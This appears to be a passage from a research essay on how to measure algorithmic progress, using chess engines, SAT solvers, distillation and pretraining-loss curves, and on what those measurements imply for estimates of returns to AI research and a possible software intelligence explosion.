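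Another member objected that Houdini 6 was an illegal copy of Stockfish, with some changes. If so, the match resembles one between an old Stockfish and a new one, which is partly an advantage for measuring progress. But the match can't show how much of the hundredfold gain came from preparation, because Stockfish 18 uses a trained network. A match between Houdini and Stockfish 11 at long time odds would help to separate preparation from algorithmic gains.

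### The same experiment with SAT solvers

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) carried out a similar exchange with SAT solvers on real old hardware. A SAT solver looks for true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. Stored answers play little part in this field because solvers have nothing like an opening book or endgame table that covers every new formula.

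The researchers ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III and a 2019 server. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 formulas. The memory limit was the same on both machines, so the server could not gain an advantage from having more memory.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, formulas solved | 37 to 73 (average 53) | 71 to 93 (average 80) |
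| New solvers, formulas solved | 77 to 106 (average 94) | 188 to 195 (average 191) |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better on average than old solvers on the new one. When Fichte and colleagues counted a formula as solved if any of a team's three solvers succeeded, the teams tied at 124. They concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

Software's share of the improvement again depends on the order of the upgrades. Upgrading only the computer added 27 formulas and upgrading only the solver added 41, but upgrading both added 138. Software accounts for 111 of the 138 (80 percent) if the computer is upgraded first, but only 41 (30 percent) if the solver is. As in chess, much of the improvement required both upgrades, and here neither a large stored table nor a trained network can explain it.

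Adaptation to modern hardware probably explains part of it. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 SAT solver competition, solved 195 formulas on the new computer, more than any other solver. On the old computer it solved only 77, compared with 106 for Glucose, a solver from 2016. The researchers had no firm explanation but suspected MapleSat19's data structures, its rules for learning and restarting, and heavy tuning for modern hardware.

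SAT solvers also benefit from some preparation. Their developers tune settings by running the solvers on large collections of problems, and had often used these same 200 problems to do so. Some of the new solvers' lead may therefore come from tests that would have taken too long on a 1999 computer, much as some of the lead of Stockfish's handcrafted versions comes from Fishtest.

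## What should AI forecasters count as algorithmic progress?

Which gains count depends on whether the forecast assumes that computing power will grow. Forecasters should leave out gains that needed more and more preparation compute when estimating how far AI systems could improve AI software on a fixed stock of computers, but they can include them when predicting what developers will be able to do in ten years. The best-known estimate from chess includes these gains, yet it has been used in forecasts that assume a fixed stock of computers.

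### Returns to research

Christiano and later forecasters wanted to know how much performance rises with research effort, because AI systems may eventually do AI research themselves. Better software would then let the same computers do more research, which would improve the software further. This loop could speed up or die down.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a growth model that the economist Charles Jones (not the Jones of the Hex experiments) introduced in 1995:

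growth rate of *A* = θ × *A*^(−β) × *I*^λ

Here *A* is the efficiency of the software, *I* is the research input and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra input speeds up progress at a given moment, and β sets how much harder progress becomes as the software improves. Their ratio, *r* = λ/β, is called the returns to research. In the long run, efficiency grows *r* times as fast as the input.

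The Epoch AI essay *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains why it matters whether *r* is above or below 1. Suppose AI systems do all the research, running on a fixed stock of computers. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run, so *I* is proportional to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Each improvement makes the next one come faster if *r* is above 1, while progress slows down if *r* is below 1.

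Several forecasts depend on estimates of this number. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, weighs the feedback from AI researchers against diminishing returns. A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, acknowledges that both studies draw heavily on Epoch's estimates and says that the AI 2027 forecast relies on them less.

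### The Stockfish estimate

Few software fields have frequent measurements of both progress and effort, but computer chess has them for Stockfish. Erdil and colleagues measured progress with 255 data points from the project's published Elo tests, starting in 2013. They converted a gain of *E* Elo into an efficiency factor of exp(*E*/142.987), so about 99 Elo counts as a doubling of speed. They measured effort by the number of tests Fishtest completed each day.

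Efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives *r* = 2.4, but this shortcut is reliable only under restrictive conditions, such as long, steady growth in both. Fitting the model to the whole series gave λ = 0.392 and β = 0.476, so *r* = 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15.

An *r* of 0.825 implies a very gradual slowdown. With these exponents, the growth rate falls by about 6 percent each time efficiency doubles, and after a thousandfold improvement it would still be 56 percent of its starting value. Epoch AI calls the result weak evidence against a runaway loop, and the standard error is large enough that the true value could be above 1.

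The link between effort and progress is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but part of it could come from progress increasing effort. Volunteers may offer more computing power when the project is going well, and Erdil and colleagues did not try to correct for that.

Erdil and colleagues also did not separate the learned evaluation from the rest of the engine. The efficiency series jumps in 2020, when Stockfish adopted its neural network. They kept the jump in the data and chose a noise model that allows occasional large upward jumps. Their model has no term for the compute that trained the networks or produced Leela's games. They do warn, in a general discussion of measurement, that counting researchers can miss growth in the compute used for experiments.

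### How preparation compute changes the estimate

The earlier Elo figures are enough for a rough correction. Log efficiency growth of 0.55 a year, at 143 Elo per unit, is about 79 Elo a year, or 786 in ten years. Stockfish's tests show the same pace, with a gain of 631 Elo in eight years. In the Jones model, reducing all the growth in log efficiency by some fraction reduces *r* by the same fraction.

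The network's lead over the handcrafted evaluation grew by about 157 Elo, from 93 when it was introduced in 2020 to about 250 by August 2023.

| Elo removed | Gain left over ten years (Elo) | *r* by simple division | Fitted *r*, scaled in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 786 | 2.4 | 0.83 |
| The first network's 93 | 693 | 2.1 | 0.73 |
| The later 157 | 629 | 1.9 | 0.66 |
| All 250 | 536 | 1.6 | 0.56 |

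The difference between 0.83 and 0.56 is larger than it looks. If λ stays the same, the growth rate now falls by 19 percent with each doubling, and after a thousandfold improvement it is 12 percent of its starting value.

The last column is approximate because it spreads the removed Elo evenly over the decade. The network's gains all came after mid-2020, so a new fit without them would show progress slowing late in the series and might give an even lower *r*. But the noise model may already attribute part of the 2020 jump to chance, and if so, removing the jump would change *r* less.

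Converting Elo to efficiency is at least as big a problem, because the choice of conversion alone can put chess on either side of the threshold. The formula converts the 631 Elo between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 to a factor of 82, but hippke's match between them gave 32. Using 32 would lower *r* to about 0.65. For versions 14 and 17, the formula's factor is too small. It converts their gap of 164 Elo, in sixty-second games from lopsided openings, to a factor of 3.1, but version 14 was still behind with eight times as much time. A conversion that fitted this match would raise *r* to at least 1.5.

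The count of tests, used here to measure effort, also partly measures computing, because Fishtest runs on volunteers' machines. If the number of machines stayed fixed, a million AI programmers could propose more changes, and perhaps better ones, but Fishtest could not play more games. An *r* of 0.825 therefore applies to a project whose ideas and testing capacity grew together. The count also ignores the length of each test. Detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many games, so if improvements got smaller, the computing per test probably rose, which would mean the true input grew faster than 23 percent a year.

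Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, make the equivalent correction for language models. They use growth rates in natural logs for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025: 1.3 a year for computing, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. Computing takes about two thirds of research spending, so they give it that weight:

*r* = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

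If computing then stops growing, AI researchers can increase only the labour term, and the effective returns fall to a third of that, or 0.32. Reducing their central estimates to a third puts all of them below 1. The chess figure would fall to about 0.28, though the two-thirds weight on computing comes from OpenAI's budget and the right weight for Stockfish is unknown. The formula also assumes that more labour can partly make up for missing experiments, and if it can't, the loop stalls whatever *r* is.

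### Should stored knowledge count?

The argument for excluding precomputed knowledge is that the model's runaway scenario holds computing constant, so its *r* should describe what research achieves with constant computing. Leela's self-play took roughly 2.6 million chip-hours. Including Stockfish's gains from those games in *r* would count results that AI researchers could not get without more chips.

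Forecasters have reason to count gains that depend on growing computing power, because developers do get more chips. A forecast of AI capabilities in 2035 that excluded all such gains would be too low. Epoch AI observes that hardware and software have improved at similar speeds, perhaps because faster machines let researchers try more complex ideas.

A new method for turning computation into stored knowledge is also an algorithmic advance. A rule that excludes neural networks and endgame tables would also exclude Yu Nasu's network design and Ronald de Man's table generator.

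Some research on using larger computers hardly shows up in efficiency figures, so they understate researchers' progress in this area. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes how much work it takes to keep chips busy as they get faster and training runs use more of them. A company that used the same share of its chips' peak speed this year as last year appears to have made no progress, although it may have needed a year of engineering to maintain that share.

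A forecast that holds computing fixed depends on the level at which it is fixed. An AI company that stopped buying chips today would still own an enormous number of them and could use them for a great deal of precomputation. The fair test is therefore whether a precomputed resource took more computing to build than the developers had at the start of the period.

Part of the gain from Stockfish's network passes that test. Scoring the positions for the first networks took perhaps 700 to 7,000 core-hours, and the upper figure is about what the developers used to test the change that added the network. Desktop processors in 2013 were about an eighth as fast as those in 2021, so the same scoring would have taken at most about 56,000 core-hours, or less than five days on 500 volunteered cores. The 2013 team could have made such a network if it had known how, so in a series that starts in 2013,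 the network's first 93 Elo are a gain from research. In a comparison with an engine from 1995, forecasters might have to exclude most of those 93 Elo.

The later 157 Elo are harder to count as algorithmic progress, because the networks that gained them were increasingly trained on Leela's games. Removing only those 157 Elo gives an *r* of about 0.66, which seems the most reasonable value in the table for a forecast that assumes fixed computing. This value is probably a little too low, since some of the 157 Elo came from better network designs and a search that suited the network.

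### Is chess too unusual?

A commenter under *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* thought Christiano's experiment would reveal little about AI in general. The commenter argued that chess programs improved through "an accumulation of narrow, chess specific tricks", such as compact ways to store a position and tables for openings and endings, without any fundamental insight. Chess has a long, smooth record because progress was slow and steady, so in the commenter's view, choosing it for that record introduces selection bias. In other fields, the commenter wrote, a single paper has cut the computing needed by 20 orders of magnitude, and in some old problems nearly all the improvement comes from hardware. On this view, chess would be evidence about future AI only if someone first showed that the two have a similar balance of algorithmic and hardware gains.

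Christiano replied that machine learning is also a slow accumulation of little tricks. He knew of very few cases where one paper brought such a huge gain on a problem people already cared about, and asked for examples. He expected AI that helps with research to resemble chess, logic solvers, image classification and factoring more than multiplication, where there is little left to improve. He thought someone who learns the facts about many fields will usually predict a new one better than someone who rejects each field as unrepresentative.

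Christiano's argument works best with several fields, and Erdil and colleagues estimated four more:

| Field | Median *r* | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

All four medians are above the chess estimate, but the comparison is weak. The input in these fields is the number of people publishing papers, not the number of tests, and each estimate uses a single average rate of progress. Erdil and colleagues inferred the rate for SAT solvers by combining Fichte and colleagues' finding that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware with the rule of thumb that hardware efficiency doubles every two years. Epoch AI gives chess more weight than the other fields because chess has the best data, which is the kind of reason the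 commenter distrusted.

The objection is also weaker than it once was. It fits the handcrafted engines well, but since 2021 Stockfish has improved partly by training a small, fast network on the output of a larger one, much as AI companies do with language models.

### Small models trained on large ones

In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. They can also have the larger model write training text for the small one, which is one kind of synthetic data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives an early example of distillation, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the abilities of Google's language model BERT and took 3 percent as much compute to train.

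If we count only the small model's training, this is a 33-fold gain in efficiency. But if training BERT took 100 units of compute, producing DistilBERT required those 100 as well as its own 3. For a single small model the total is 103, slightly worse than training BERT alone. If a hundred small models share the same large one, each uses 3 units plus a 1-unit share of BERT's training, and the gain is 25-fold. As with endgame tables, the initial computation saves compute overall only if it is reused enough.

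According to the same essay, estimates of progress typically leave out the larger model's compute and so record a big gain in efficiency. The essay adds that this gain is of limited use at the frontier. If the largest run so far used 10^25 operations, distillation can reproduce that model's abilities with fewer, but it does not let anyone reach higher abilities with the same 10^25.

How much the omission matters depends on which rate a forecaster wants. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* summarises an earlier study of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In that study, the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, instead measured how quickly the compute needed to match an ability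 falls once a model has reached it.

Scher estimated how fast the training compute needed to reach a given score on an index of ten benchmarks was falling. For each of a series of scores, Scher fitted a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. A weighted average of the slopes gives a 57-fold reduction a year, and the median gives 16-fold. Scher's best guess, taking other evidence into account, was 20-fold, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200.

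*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* dropped distilled models from its main analysis because compute used on other models could distort the relation between a model's own training compute and its abilities. Scher calls this unprincipled, since developers will by default use existing models to help train new ones. Scher is right when the question is how fast other developers can catch up. A government that wants to know how soon a small company could copy a dangerous ability should count distillation, because the larger model will already exist. Scher carefully distinguishes this rate from how fast the leading models can improve with a fixed amount of compute. A forecast of the second rate would overstate progress if it counted gains from distillation but ignored the compute used to train the larger model.

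A critic in the comments suspected that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, accounted for the result. Scher removed both, and the average fell from 57 to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew that claim but still thought the method overestimated progress. Later models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and many of them reason at length before answering, which uses more compute per answer. Scher counts only training compute, so shifting compute from training to use can look like a gain in efficiency. In chess, counting only the compute used during play can make a shift from play to training look like a gain.

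Gains from larger training runs can also be mistaken for gains from new ideas. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, compared with 60-fold in one earlier estimate and 20- to 50-fold in another. By contrast, the choice between Adam and SGD, two standard training procedures, made about the same difference at every scale they tested.

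In Epoch AI's essay on software progress, the estimated efficiency gain from the LSTM to a modern transformer is more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 operations. Most of it comes from two changes, the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and amount of training data. Anyone measuring progress year by year would have seen efficiency keep rising as companies scaled up, even if nobody had found another idea. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, so the figure for 10^23 is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also didn't test better data, which the essay describes as the larger source of progress.

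These findings have opposing effects on estimates of *r*. The essay's author guesses that efficiency now improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. Because *r* is proportional to the growth rate, this change alone would multiply *r* by ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. But if much of the tenfold gain came from larger training runs, or from large models that taught small ones, research effort accounts for less of it. On balance, the author came to think that a runaway loop was less likely than before, but didn't rule it out.

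### The acceleration of 2026

The same accounting problem affects recent data on pretraining loss. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from its own codebase. The loss is measured as log-perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

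gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation, without claiming that it is definitely true. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and the model it finished around March 2026 combined two years of delayed research. The company then used the computing it had accumulated for several larger runs in quick succession. If so, much of the bend comes from catching up on scale, and a forecaster should not extrapolate it as a new pace of research.

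Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter who thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently, not from having more of it. Even if that is true, the efficiency could come from better algorithms or from training text written by expensive earlier models.

Forecasters can't use the published curve to distinguish these explanations, because it plots only loss against release date. It doesn't show how much compute each model took, how much of its training text came from other models, or what those other models cost.

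Even work done after pretraining could affect the curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which adds Anthropic's own loss curve, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. This is true of the model being measured, but a model that has been through reinforcement learning can write better training text for its successor. The successor's loss then reflects computing that its own pretraining budget leaves out.

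The choice of test text can also distort measured progress. If earlier OpenAI models wrote some of the code in the test set, a new model trained on their output would predict that code better, and the drop in its loss would overstate its gain in general ability.
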